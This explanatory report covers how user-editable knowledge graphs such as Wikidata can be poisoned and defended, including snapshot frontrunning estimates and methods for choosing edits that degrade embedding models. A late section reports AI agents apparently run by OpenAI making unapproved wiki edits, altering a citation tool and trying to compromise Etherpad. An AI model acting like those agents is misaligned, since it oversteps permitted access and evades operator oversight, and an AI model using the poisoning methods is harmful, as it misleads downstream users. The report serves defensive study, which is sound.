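# Poisoning User-Editable Knowledge Graphs: How Wikidata and Similar Open Databases Can Be Altered and Defended

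## Open knowledge graphs and what it means to poison one

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. For example, a link named "capital" runs from Bulgaria to Sofia, and one named "anthem" runs from Bulgaria to the song Mila Rodino. A program can follow these links without interpreting sentences. Wikidata is the largest knowledge graph that the public can edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, launched it in 2012, and the German association Wikimedia Deutschland does most of the development. Wikidata supplies data to Wikipedia in more than 300 languages, and search engines, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri and various AI models also use it, as Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues note in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025).

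Anyone can edit Wikidata, with or without an account, so a stranger can add a false statement that all the systems that use its data will read. Poisoning means changing data on purpose so that a system that reads it or learns from it gives wrong results.

### One item, piece by piece

Each thing that Wikidata covers has a page called an item. The item for the novelist Douglas Adams has the identifier Q42, which is the same in every language and doesn't change when the rest of the page is edited. Editors can add a label (the name), a short description and aliases in any number of languages. Two items can share a label. For example, the singer Elvis Presley (Q303) and his album of the same name (Q610926) are both labeled "Elvis Presley". Only the combination of label and description has to be unique.

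The facts themselves sit in statements. Wiki Education's *Statements and qualifiers*, a training module for new editors, takes one from Adams's page: the property "educated at", with the value "St John's College". As a triple, meaning one fact in three parts, it reads

(Douglas Adams, educated at, St John's College)

or, in identifiers,

(Q42, P69, Q691283).

The subject is the item, and the relation is one of more than ten thousand properties. Here the value is another item with its own statements, and links like this one form the graph. Values can also be text, dates, quantities or coordinates.

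A statement usually contains more than its triple. Qualifiers narrow it with details such as when Adams attended, what he studied and which degree he took. References point to a source. Every statement also has a rank, which is "normal" by default. Editors can change it to "preferred" for the most current value or the one that best represents consensus. They can change it to "deprecated" for a value they consider wrong but want to keep on record. Wikidata's glossary uses "claim" for the property and value with any qualifiers, and "statement" for the claim together with its references and rank.

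When a Wikidata property has several values, their ranks determine which ones outside users see. According to the 2022 version of Wikidata's help page on ranks, queries and Wikipedia's fact boxes use normal-ranked values only when a property has no preferred one. Editors seldom explain the ranks they choose. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs changes from Wikidata's edit history, found a stated reason for 35 percent of deprecations and for only 4 percent of preferred statements.

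A bare triple has no qualifiers, references or rank. The standard datasets for testing attacks consist mostly of bare triples. Many applications also retrieve only the value, so a reviewer looking at the page may see much more than the application receives.

### How large it is, and who does the work

By October 2026 Wikidata held more than 123 million entities, nearly all of them items. BigDATAwire's *Scaling the Knowledge Graph Behind Wikipedia* (2025) reported about 16 billion triples, including labels, qualifiers and references as well as facts.

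Much of the graph is rarely edited. Cortés and colleagues processed the entire edit history up to June 2025, covering 120.8 million entities and 2.31 billion revisions (a revision is one saved version of a page). Some 45 million of the entities were records of scholarly articles and 8 million were astronomical objects, mostly imported in bulk. More than half of the articles and 84 percent of the astronomical objects had never been updated. Another 36 million entities had fewer than ten changes to their values. Editors work with any regularity on only the remaining 31 million or so, roughly a quarter of the graph. The scholarly records are now also separate for anyone who queries the data. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, reports that the Foundation finished dividing the query service in January 2026, although the wiki that people edit remains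 undivided.

Wikidata receives 300 to 1,100 edits a minute, according to Cortés and colleagues. Trokhymovych and colleagues give about ten a second, which is within that range and amounts to about 860,000 a day. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reports Wikimedia Foundation statistics showing that bots, which are programs that edit through their own accounts, make 52 percent of all edits and people make 48 percent. In the early years, bots made more than 90 percent. Batch tools such as QuickStatements, which uploads a list of statements at once, have accounted for around 60 percent of human edits, though fewer than one in twenty editors used them.

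Wikidata has only about 24,000 active registered editors in a typical month, along with 20,000 anonymous editors and 100 bots, according to Koutsiana and colleagues. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase* also counts just over 24,000 volunteers. There are more than six million registered accounts, according to Farda-Sarbas's 2024 doctoral thesis on Wikidata. Koutsiana and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that 2 percent of registered editors made 95 percent of the edits, and a 2018 finding that anonymous editors contributed 0.5 percent. These proportions may have changed since then. If the 2 percent figure still held, fewer than 500 of today's active editors would be making nearly all the edits, and most items would have no regular human editor.

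### Editable, extracted and curated graphs

How an outsider can alter a knowledge graph depends on how facts are added to it. On Wikidata, people enter facts directly into the database, and their changes are public at once. Freebase worked the same way until its owner, Google, announced in December 2014 that it would close the site in favour of Wikidata. Researchers still use Freebase data because several standard test datasets are extracts from it. An attacker can enter a false fact directly into a graph of this type, but defenders can check the page history to see which account made the change and when. Newcomers also face some limits, since administrators can block accounts and protect pages, and a new property has to go through a public discussion before anyone can use it.

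Users cannot edit DBpedia's facts directly. A program extracts them from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside articles, and converts them into triples, with a community overseeing the process. To change a DBpedia fact, an outsider has to change the Wikipedia article and wait for the next extraction. Cortés and colleagues note that DBpedia publishes a snapshot every four months and loses whatever changed in between. An error that Wikipedia's editors fix within a day will therefore usually not reach DBpedia, but one that is present when the extraction runs stays in that release even after the article is corrected. YAGO, another public graph, is built by a fully automated process, and its recent versions take most of their facts from Wikidata, so a false statement in Wikidata can pass into YAGO.

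Specialists curate other graphs. The US National Library of Medicine's Unified Medical Language System connects medical vocabularies, and MITRE ATT&CK, from the non-profit organisation MITRE, links hacking groups to the techniques and software they use. Staff decide what goes into these graphs, so an outsider would have to deceive a curator, break into an account or manipulate the documents that curators read. Some medical graphs, however, include triples that a program extracted from the abstracts of published papers, so a false sentence in a paper may be enough to poison them. Organisations can also use Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata, for their own collections and choose who may edit them; the National Library of Nigeria is one user. Few curated graphs publish an edit history as complete as Wikidata's, which is one reason researchers have mostly studied attacks on them in private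 copies.

### Poisoning, vandalism, error and bias

A mistake, vandalism and poisoning can all produce the same false triple. Suppose somebody changes Douglas Adams's college from St John's, Cambridge, to St John's, Oxford. This could be a mistake, since the colleges share a name and an editor or matching program can easily pick the wrong one from a list. It is vandalism if the editor meant to do harm, whatever the goal, and poisoning if the goal was to make a system that reads the graph answer a question wrongly.

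Vandalism and poisoning overlap but differ in their target. In 2017, someone replaced Bulgaria's anthem with the pop song "Despacito", and Siri then gave that song's name to iPhone users. The edit was vandalism, and the person may or may not have been targeting Siri. Poisoning does not require adding a false statement, because removing a true one can mislead a reader just as well.

Biased editing is harder to classify. A biased editor may believe every statement they add, and may add only true ones that all favour the same company or the same side of a border dispute. Often there is no agreed answer to measure the bias against. Koutsiana and colleagues found that 62 percent of the controversial Wikidata discussions they studied closed without consensus, while vandals and other disruptive users made up about 1 percent of the participants. Most of these disputes were between people acting in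 good faith, and many were about procedure rather than facts. It seems sensible to use "poisoning" only when the editor is trying to mislead a downstream system, though an outside observer will often be unable to tell whether that is the intent.

Researchers who work with live data do not know editors' intent. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore used reverts, the edits that undo earlier edits, as their sign of vandalism, excluding self-reverts and edit wars. They also asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 revisions as "keep", "revert" or "not sure", and the editor marked 245 "not sure". The sample deliberately spanned the whole range of suspicion scores, so this share is not the rate for edits in general, but it gives an idea of how often a knowledgeable person cannot decide about a change. Revert records also include only edits that somebody noticed, so they miss a poisoning edit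 made to look ordinary for as long as it works.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and powers

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For a knowledge graph one can write it compactly. Let G be the set of triples. The attacker chooses a set A to add and a set D to remove, and the system that reads the graph then works from

G′ = (G \ D) ∪ A, with |A| + |D| ≤ k,

where k is the attack budget, the number of triples the attacker may add or remove. Changing a value uses up two, because the old triple goes and a new one comes.

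An attacker may want to change a single answer or do general damage. In the first case, the attacker wants the system to give a particular wrong answer to a chosen question, preferably while still answering other questions correctly so that the attack attracts no suspicion. In the second, the attacker wants to lower accuracy over a large set of questions, and it hardly matters which answers go wrong. Results for one goal can't be assumed to apply to the other, because an attack too small to noticeably lower a system's average score may be large enough to change the answer to one chosen question.

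Anyone can download all of Wikidata, including its complete edit history. But an outside attacker usually doesn't know which triples the target system fetches, when it last took a snapshot, whether it filters by reference or rank, or what model, if any, it trains on the data (some models learn an embedding, a list of numbers for each entity and relation). Researchers call an attacker who knows all of this "white-box" and one who can at most ask the system questions and see its answers "black-box". A white-box result is best read as an estimate of the worst case.

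In a study, the researcher decides what the attacker can do. In a private copy of a graph, the attacker can add or remove any triple, and the change persists. On live Wikidata, an ordinary editor can add, change or remove statements on most items, but only an administrator can delete an item. Other people can also undo an edit. The formula above doesn't account for this, or for labels, descriptions and ranks, which ordinary editors can change. The same attacker can alter DBpedia only through Wikipedia, and may be able to add a fact to a curated medical graph through a document but not remove one.

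Attack studies measure changes in triples, while Wikidata's logs record revisions, and a single revision can hold many changes. Cortés and colleagues found 546,654 entities with exactly one revision each, and those revisions contained 13 value changes on average. On the item for Jack London's novel *The Call of the Wild*, one property had gone through 22,238 value changes in a history of 14,302 revisions. An attack limited to twenty triples might therefore take anywhere from one to twenty edits on the live site.

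### Why a false value is not like a false sentence

A reader may notice a false sentence in an encyclopedia article because it contradicts the paragraph above, its tone is off, or it has no footnote. A program that requests a value from Wikidata gets the value without those cues. Lydia Pintscher, who leads the Wikidata portfolio at Wikimedia Deutschland, told BigDATAwire that one simple request will return a picture of the current mayor of Berlin. She also said that the travel assistant KDE Itinerary uses Wikidata to find which side of the road a country drives on and which plug adapter a visitor needs. The traveller sees an instruction on a phone, with no source or history attached. Wikidata often records more about where a fact came from than prose does, and in a form that software can check, but the program has to request that information.

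Wikipedia's prose is also split into separate language editions, so a mistake in the German Wikipedia stays in German until somebody translates it. But each Wikidata entity has one version, whose labels editors translate, as *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025) explains, so a wrong date of birth is wrong in every language at once. Wikipedia automatically updates figures such as populations and birth dates from Wikidata, and voice assistants, travel apps and quiz games use the same values. A correction spreads just as widely, at least to products that read the live data rather than an old copy.

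Then there are questions that need several facts in a row. At which university did the author of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* study? A program can answer by following three triples:

(The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy, author, Douglas Adams)
(Douglas Adams, educated at, St John's College)
(St John's College, part of, University of Cambridge)

If the middle triple is changed to name the Oxford college, the program follows a different final triple, which is true, and arrives at the University of Oxford. Checking that final triple against a reliable source would reveal no error. A false link further along the chain does more harm. If the Cambridge college itself were listed as part of Oxford, the program would assign all its former students to the wrong university, without any edits to their own pages.

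## How an outside edit enters Wikidata and reaches the systems that read it

Siri's answer that Bulgaria's national anthem was "Despacito" came to light in early October 2017. Segarra (2017) covered the mistake for Fortune on 5 October in *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*. IBTimes UK's *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'* reported that a Reddit user noticed it first. iDrop News' *Siri Believed Smash-Hit ‘Despacito’ Was Bulgaria’s National Anthem* confirmed that Siri was giving the right answer, "Mila Rodino", again within about a day.

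Press reports at the time did not trace the answer to Wikidata. IBTimes UK called the cause unclear, and iDrop News passed on guesses that it was a leftover from Microsoft's Bing, which Apple had just replaced as Siri's search engine, or came from a vandalised Wikipedia article. Later accounts usually blame an edit to the anthem statement on Wikidata's item for Bulgaria. The answer fits that explanation, because Siri gave the song's name and a short description of it. A program that followed a link from Bulgaria to the item for "Despacito" would return both, while a false sentence in an article about Bulgaria would be less likely to produce such an answer. This is an inference from the answer alone, so the route from the edit to the iPhone is partly a reconstruction.

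### Who can edit which items

Visitors can edit most Wikidata items without an account. Wikimedia's wikis used to show an unregistered editor's IP address in the page history, but they are replacing it with a temporary account name. English Wikipedia switched on 4 November 2025, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page. Administrators and some other trusted users can still look up the address and list all edits from the same network.

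Registering an account adds few rights at first. Wikidata treats an account as established, or "autoconfirmed", once it is four days old and has made 50 edits. This matters mainly because only established accounts can edit semi-protected items. Volunteers agreed on the 50-edit requirement in March 2013.

For years Wikidata's administrators used semi-protection sparingly, even on items that thousands of pages relied on. Besides facts, an item holds the links that connect the Bulgarian, English and Japanese Wikipedia articles about the same thing, and these need updating whenever somebody creates, renames or deletes one of the articles. Semi-protection would stop an editor with ten years of experience on the Bulgarian Wikipedia but hardly any edits on Wikidata from adding their new article to the item. It can also stop a renamed article from being matched to its item automatically. Volunteers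 on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's bug tracker, have therefore asked for a form of protection that covers names and facts but leaves the article links open.

In 2019 the community agreed to protect items based on how many pages use them. Under the plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, a program lists every unprotected item that 500 or more Wikimedia pages use, and a bot then semi-protects those items. Items that fall below the threshold are supposed to lose the protection. The list is private because it would show an attacker which heavily used items are still unprotected. A later, undated count in the Phabricator thread on item protection listed 48,097 items with indefinite semi-protection, or about one in 2,500 of the roughly 123 million entities Wikidata holds today.

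The rule counts only pages on Wikimedia's own sites. It would leave a small company's item unprotected if only three Wikipedia pages used it, even though chatbots may rely on that item to answer who runs the company. Country items are used in so many articles that the rule covers them, but not all of them were protected before it existed. In *protection level propagation*, a Wikimedia Phabricator discussion that began after the Siri incident, one administrator described having just semi-protected the items for every current sovereign state. So in 2017, anyone may well have been able to change the anthem in Bulgaria's item with one edit and no account.

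That discussion started from a different worry. Some people thought that when Wikipedia's administrators protected an article on a topic in the news, vandals moved on to the matching Wikidata item. One proposal was to copy protection automatically from the articles to the item. A volunteer tested the idea on ten items that unregistered users from Spanish-speaking countries had vandalised, and found that nine of the matching Spanish articles had no protection. The sample was tiny, but nobody in the discussion offered a larger one.

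### Bots, bulk edits and removals

People who want to run a bot on Wikidata apply on a public page, where they describe the task and other editors discuss it. Farda-Sarbas, Nest and Müller-Birn (2019) collected all 683 such requests from October 2012 to 2018. They studied the approval process because earlier research had raised concerns about the quality of data that bots add, including a lack of quality control. Approval covers an operator and a task, not each value the bot later writes, so a bot that copies from an outside database will also copy any false entry that somebody has placed there.

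All programs that use Wikidata are subject to speed limits. According to Wikidata's data access page, operators should avoid sending too many requests at once and should pause if the server replies "429 Too Many Requests". The page also recommends the maxlag setting, which makes the server refuse a request when its databases have fallen behind. These measures exist mostly to keep the site running. They slow down someone trying to alter fifty thousand items, but don't hinder a change to a single entry, such as an anthem.

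Removing a statement from Wikidata is an ordinary edit, but attack papers often let their simulated attacker add triples and not remove them, on the grounds that removal needs special permission. This assumption may come from confusing statement removal with the deletion of a whole item, which Wikidata's guide to adminship treats as a task for administrators. A study that rules out removals therefore understates what an ordinary editor can do on Wikidata.

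### From a saved edit to an answer

A product can pick up a saved edit fastest by requesting data directly from Wikidata. Every item has a web address that returns its data, and the Wikidata Query Service handles broader requests, such as a list of every country and its anthem. The service handled more than 100 million queries a month in 2018, according to Malyshev et al. (2018), and several Wikipedia features used it.

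Wikidata's interface for single items has a "simple" option that returns only the best-ranked statements, without qualifiers or references. During the vandalism, a program that used this option for Bulgaria would have received "Despacito" with no reference to check it against.

Companies that need a lot of data usually keep their own copy. They can update it from a public stream of recent changes or from the feeds described in Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikidata API*, a service for organisations that reuse Wikimedia's content on a large scale. The service provides full snapshots and sends changes either continuously or in hourly batches. A customer on the hourly feed could receive both a false anthem and its correction up to an hour late. The customer's product may also keep a cache of earlier answers to avoid looking everything up again, and Wikidata's own servers answer some requests from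 a cache.

Search engines add another stage. The panel of facts beside Google's results comes from Google's own knowledge graph, which combines many sources. There, a true value from another source may override a false one from Wikidata, or the false value may remain after Wikidata's editors have corrected their copy. In the Bulgarian case, iDrop News noted that Google Assistant reportedly gave the right answer while Siri gave the wrong one. Siri was giving the right answer again within about a day, but it's unclear whether it had received updated data or someone at Apple had corrected the answer by hand.

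### Wrong names on Wikipedia, wrong answers from Siri

Wikipedia is one of the largest users of Wikidata, and its infoboxes provide the clearest evidence of how errors spread. On 8 March 2018 somebody changed the Russian label of the item for Russia to "mainkra", and thousands of articles on the Russian Wikipedia then displayed that word instead of the country's name. Another editor reverted the change in less than an hour, but many readers saw it for longer because the articles were slow to update, according to the report on Phabricator. The incident led to a request for better protection.

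Somebody also changed Iraq's label to "Iran", and the wrong name spread to several Wikipedias. In this case the correction did not spread, and the administrator who dealt with it wrote in the discussion about protection levels that many biographies were left with a nonsensical cause of death. Wikipedia's servers show most readers a stored copy of each article and have to rebuild that copy when the underlying data changes. If they rebuild it after the bad edit but not after the revert, the error stays on display even though Wikidata is correct.

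Neither edit changed a triple. A biography that linked to the item for Iraq still linked to the same item, which now had the wrong name. The attack budget, as most studies calculate it, would therefore be zero for an edit that altered thousands of pages. Names also attract the most vandalism. A participant in the same discussion cited a 2015 study of harmful Wikidata edits by unregistered users, in which 63 percent of the edits changed labels, descriptions or aliases, 31 percent changed links to articles and only 5 percent changed statements. The Bulgarian anthem case, if it was a Wikidata edit, belongs to the 5 percent. These proportions describe vandalism better than poisoning, because someone trying to fool a particular system might choose different edits.

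Some incidents that look similar involved Wikipedia, not Wikidata. Siri once showed an obscene picture to users who asked about Donald Trump. 9to5Mac suspected that Siri had picked up the picture while his Wikipedia entry was vandalised and had not yet refreshed, and Wikipedia then confirmed the vandalism to the site. Siri also once described Reuven Rivlin, then president of Israel, as the leader of "the Zionist occupation state". Ynetnews' *Apple's Siri calls Rivlin 'president of Zionist occupation state'* attributed this to tampering with his Wikipedia page.

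These five incidents provide little firm evidence that a false Wikidata statement has reached a voice assistant. Two have a documented origin in Wikidata, but their reported damage was on Wikipedia. Another two have a documented origin in Wikipedia and caused their reported damage through Siri. Only the Bulgarian case seems to link Wikidata to Siri, and its cause is the least certain of the five. The administrator who protected the country items wrote that vandals were often aiming at Google and Siri, sometimes after seeing it done on social media. This is an impression from cleaning up the edits, and the administrator gave no count.

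### Timing an edit to reach a snapshot

Anyone who needs a large part of Wikidata downloads a snapshot, which Wikidata publishes weekly. The full files come to about 150 gigabytes, and Wikidata's developer FAQ lists the lack of later updates as one of their drawbacks. As with a DBpedia release, if Bulgaria's item listed the wrong anthem when the software copied it, the error would stay in that snapshot and in everything people built from it.

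An attacker might try to time a harmful edit so that a snapshot captures it before anyone undoes it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this attack frontrunning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied how well it would work on Wikipedia, whose snapshots supply training text for many language models. They used only published records and made no edits.

Wikimedia took snapshots of English Wikipedia twice a month, on the 1st and the 20th, and each took nearly a day to complete. The software copied the articles in a regular order and at a steady pace, so the timing of one snapshot was a good guide to the next. The researchers could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when the software would copy a given article. They could only narrow the actual copying time to a range, which added roughly another 30 minutes of uncertainty.

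They then measured how long bad edits last. They took all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reverts by phrases common in editors' comments, and assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it. About 32 percent of the reverts came more than an hour after the bad edit. An attacker who could time an edit to within an hour would therefore succeed fairly often.

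The final estimate combines the two measurements. For N articles it comes to

share = (1/N) Σ bᵢ (1 − rᵢ),

where bᵢ is 1 if the edit lands before the software copies article i and 0 if it lands too late, and rᵢ is the probability that somebody reverts it before the copying. An early edit lowers the risk of missing the snapshot but gives editors more time to notice. The researchers took the cautious end of their range in both places: the edit had to precede the earliest moment at which the copying could have happened and survive until the latest. With the best timing, the share came to 6.5 percent.

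This number is the share of articles on which a single timed edit would have got through if somebody had made one on every article in the encyclopedia. Nobody could do that, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and blocked addresses would keep a real attacker well below it. They also picked the best timing with hindsight, but they allowed only one try per article, while an attacker who cares about one article can try again at the next opportunity. A stealthy edit, which does not appear in revert records, has a much better chance than the estimate implies and hardly needs the timing.

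They compared the 6.5 percent with earlier poisoning attacks, which often needed to control only 0.01 percent of the training data. The comparison is loose because the 0.01 percent figure comes from models trained on image-caption pairs rather than encyclopedia text.

Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia that the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.95 percent to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the moment of copying easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text.

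Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. They estimated that vandalism takes about 2.5 hours to catch on average, so a random order over 24 hours would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90 percent, of articles from a short-lived edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors had reverted about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the file. Both proposals do less for quiet articles, and neither helps with an edit that human reviewers find acceptable.

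Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The paper reports that several image datasets adopted a fix for a different attack, but it reports no change to Wikipedia's snapshots. The 6.5 percent figure applies to the 2022 procedure and would change if the schedule, order or length of the copying changed.

Like a Wikipedia snapshot, a Wikidata snapshot preserves any edit it captures. It is less clear whether an attacker could predict when a Wikidata edit would be captured, because Carlini and colleagues measured only Wikipedias, and the data access page describes Wikidata's exports as very slow. If long export runs are harder to predict, as the comparison between large and small Wikipedias suggests, timing an edit to Wikidata would be harder too.

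Timing an edit to land just before a snapshot matters less on items that few people watch. Suppose the software copies an item once a week (every 168 hours), and a false edit made at a random moment stands for s hours. If s is below 168, the chance that a snapshot includes the edit is s/168, which is about 0.6 percent for an edit that lasts one hour and 14 percent for one that lasts a day. An edit that lasts more than a week gets into at least one snapshot whenever it is made. Timing would make a big difference for the item on Bulgaria, which many people watch. The item for an obscure chemical compound or a village mayor may have no regular editor at all, so an attacker would not need to time the edit. Once an error is corrected, the following week's snapshot would not contain it, but that helps only the people who download that snapshot.

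### Search and agent interfaces since 2025

Until recently, developers had to know Wikidata's query language or its identifiers to get much out of it. On 1 October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland opened a vector database that developers can search with ordinary questions, announcing it in *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). Software turns each item's name, description and statements into a passage of text, and a model converts the passage into a list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts each question the same way, and the search returns the items whose lists are closest to the question's.

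The vectors come from a September 2024 snapshot, and still did in August 2026, according to Wikidata's vector database page, although the announcement promised data that was "always up to date". They cover about 30 million items that have at least one Wikipedia article. If Bulgaria's item had listed the wrong anthem when the software copied it for that snapshot, the false title would have entered the text behind Bulgaria's vectors, and correcting the live page would not have removed it. The effect would probably be small, since one wrong title in a long passage would only slightly change which questions bring up Bulgaria. Developers who follow the database page's advice to find an item through the search and then fetch its current statements from Wikidata would get the corrected anthem, but those who use the published dataset behind the vectors would get the false one. The old snapshot also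 keeps false edits made after September 2024 out of the vectors.

The same month, Wikimedia Deutschland released a read-only interface for AI agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. According to Wikidata's MCP page, the tool that lists an item's statements leaves out references, qualifiers and deprecated values. A second tool returns all of these for one property at a time. An agent that requested only the list would have read that Bulgaria's anthem was "Despacito", with no indication of where the claim came from. Most agents will probably stop at the list when it already contains an answer.

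The statements come from the live database, but the software that turns them into text caches labels, so an agent could receive a corrected statement with an outdated name. The cache is usually a minor detail, but it matters when an edit changes a name, as in the Russian and Iraqi incidents.

### Unapproved edits by AI agents

AI agents can also write to these sites, and some have done so without permission. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation it began after several organisations reported break-ins by "rogue" AI agents. OpenAI's agents had used other public wikis to communicate and coordinate with one another, and the Foundation wanted to know whether they had done the same on its sites.

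The Wikimedia Foundation found no sign of coordination and no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, but it did find edits that it believes came from agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, areas of a wiki set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation considers those potentially malicious and thinks the agents were trying to make the tool fetch data from other websites for them. Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation*, a news report on the findings, that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, so the attribution rests on the Foundation's own analysis.

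The agents affected Wikidata mostly through traffic. They crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, the shared library of images, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. The Wikimedia Foundation says this may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May.

The Foundation found no false facts and the agents seem to have been pursuing other tasks, so this was not poisoning. The rules require a bot's operator to disclose it and get the community's agreement before it edits. Nobody had applied on behalf of these agents, but their edits went through because a program without approval can still edit wherever an ordinary visitor can.

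## How false facts distort models trained on the graph

Some programs download Wikidata only to train a model that predicts missing facts, such as where a person studied. A false statement in the training copy can change the model's predictions about items that nobody edited. Correcting Wikidata doesn't fix the model until its owner retrains it on a newer copy.

During training, a graph embedding model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every entity and relation, and it uses these vectors to estimate how plausible any triple is. It learns all the vectors together, so one false triple can also shift the vectors of neighbouring items. In Wikimedia Deutschland's search database, by contrast, a false statement affects only the vector of the item that contains it.

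### One added fact in two dimensions

TransE, one of the simplest of these models, treats a relation as a step from the head of a triple to its tail. If h, r and t are the three vectors, training tries to make h + r land close to t for every triple in the graph. The score of a triple is

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖,

which is the distance between the landing point and the tail, with a minus sign so that a higher score means a more plausible triple. A perfect fit scores 0.

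Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the graph contains two facts about Douglas Adams: he was educated at St John's College, Cambridge, and he lived in London. The positions below are invented.

| Entity or relation | Vector |
|---|---|
| educated at | (2, 0) |
| residence | (0, 2) |
| St John's College, Cambridge | (3, 1) |
| St John's College, Oxford | (3, 4) |
| London | (1, 3) |
| Oxford | (1, 9) |

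To keep the arithmetic short, this example keeps these vectors fixed and lets training choose only Adams's position. Each fact pulls him towards t − r, the point from which the step lands exactly on the tail. For the Cambridge college that point is (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1), and for London it is also (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1), so Adams sits at (1, 1). From there, "educated at" leads to the Cambridge college at (3, 1), so the true fact scores 0. The Oxford college is 3 units from (3, 1) and scores −3.

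Now somebody adds the false triple (Douglas Adams, residence, Oxford). It pulls Adams towards (1, 9) − (0, 2) = (1, 7). If training minimises the sum of the squared distances, he moves to the average of the three points:

((1, 1) + (1, 1) + (1, 7)) / 3 = (1, 3).

From his new position, "educated at" leads to (3, 3), which is 2 units from the Cambridge college and 1 unit from the Oxford one, so they score −2 and −1. The model now ranks the wrong college above the right one, although nobody has changed a statement about Adams's education. If the attacker also deletes the true education fact, Adams moves to (1, 4) and the Oxford college gets the highest possible score, 0.

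A false fact has much less effect when there are many true ones. If n facts agree that Adams belongs at (1, 1), the false one moves him by 6/(n + 1), and the Oxford college ranks first only if he moves by more than 1.5. With three true facts, the colleges tie. With nineteen, he moves by 0.3, and the Cambridge college still ranks first by a wide margin.

Real training adjusts all the vectors at once, uses 50 or more dimensions, and also lowers the scores of randomly generated false triples.

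### Choosing which facts to add or delete

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, turned this effect into a method for selecting edits. Their attacker tries to raise or lower the score of one target fact with a fixed number of edits. In their experiments, they only tried to lower scores. The targets were true facts that they had kept out of the training data but that a good model should still rank highly.

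The method first calculates the direction in which moving one of the target's entities would lower the target's score fastest. Call the desired shift ε. Each possible edit then gets a rating for how much it would help:

benefit of deleting = f(h, r, t) − λ₁ f(h + ε, r, t)

benefit of adding = λ₂ f(h + ε, r, t) − λ₃ f(h, r, t)

The λs are weights. A fact is worth deleting if it fits the entity's current position well and its desired position badly, because it is holding the entity in place. A fact is worth adding if it fits the desired position well and the current one badly. The attacker makes the highest-rated edits until the budget runs out. The method moves entities rather than relations because relations are much harder to shift. Freebase had more than 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation, so each relation's vector depends on a huge number of facts.

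All these edits involve an entity in the target fact, where a careful user might look. Zhang and colleagues therefore also designed an indirect attack, which edits facts about a neighbour and relies on training to carry the disturbance back to the target. Catching it would require checking the facts of every nearby entity, and the number of these entities grows exponentially with distance from the target. But the disturbance weakens on the way, especially if it passes through an entity with many other facts.

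The attacks were tested on 100 targets each from FB15K, an extract from Freebase, and WN18, an extract from the English dictionary database WordNet. For each target, the head or the tail was removed and the model ranked all entities as replacements. The table gives TransE's Hits@10, the share of cases in which the right entity ranked in the top ten. Before any edits, it was 0.49 on FB15K and 0.70 on WN18.

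| Attack | FB15K: edits per target | FB15K: random edits | FB15K: chosen edits | WN18: edits per target | WN18: random edits | WN18: chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct adding | 8 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Direct deleting | 4 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Indirect adding | 60 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Indirect deleting | 20 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

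Deleting a single well-chosen fact per target on WN18 did more damage than adding six. For another model, RESCAL, one deletion per target cut Hits@10 from 0.72 to 0.05. The attacks did less damage on FB15K, where more facts constrain each entity, as the Adams example suggests.

The evidence that the indirect attack works is weak. Its chosen edits lowered Hits@10 by 2 to 5 points, while random edits moved the same measure by as much as 5 points in either direction. Some of the direct additions also did little better than random ones. On FB15K, eight random additions per target lowered the TransR model's score from 0.52 to 0.42, and eight chosen ones lowered it to 0.41. The number of edits per target was small, but the researchers inserted the edits for all 100 targets together, so the direct attack added about 800 facts to FB15K.

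Deletion also did more damage than addition in *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which allowed one edit per target. A language model chose each edit from a shortlist, without access to the embedding model under attack. The targets were facts that all four embedding models in the study had ranked first. The study measured damage by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if every right answer comes first and 0.5 if every one comes second. On WN18RR, a revised version of WN18, the chosen deletions cut the MRR of the embedding model ConvE to 0.14, while the chosen additions cut it only to 0.87.

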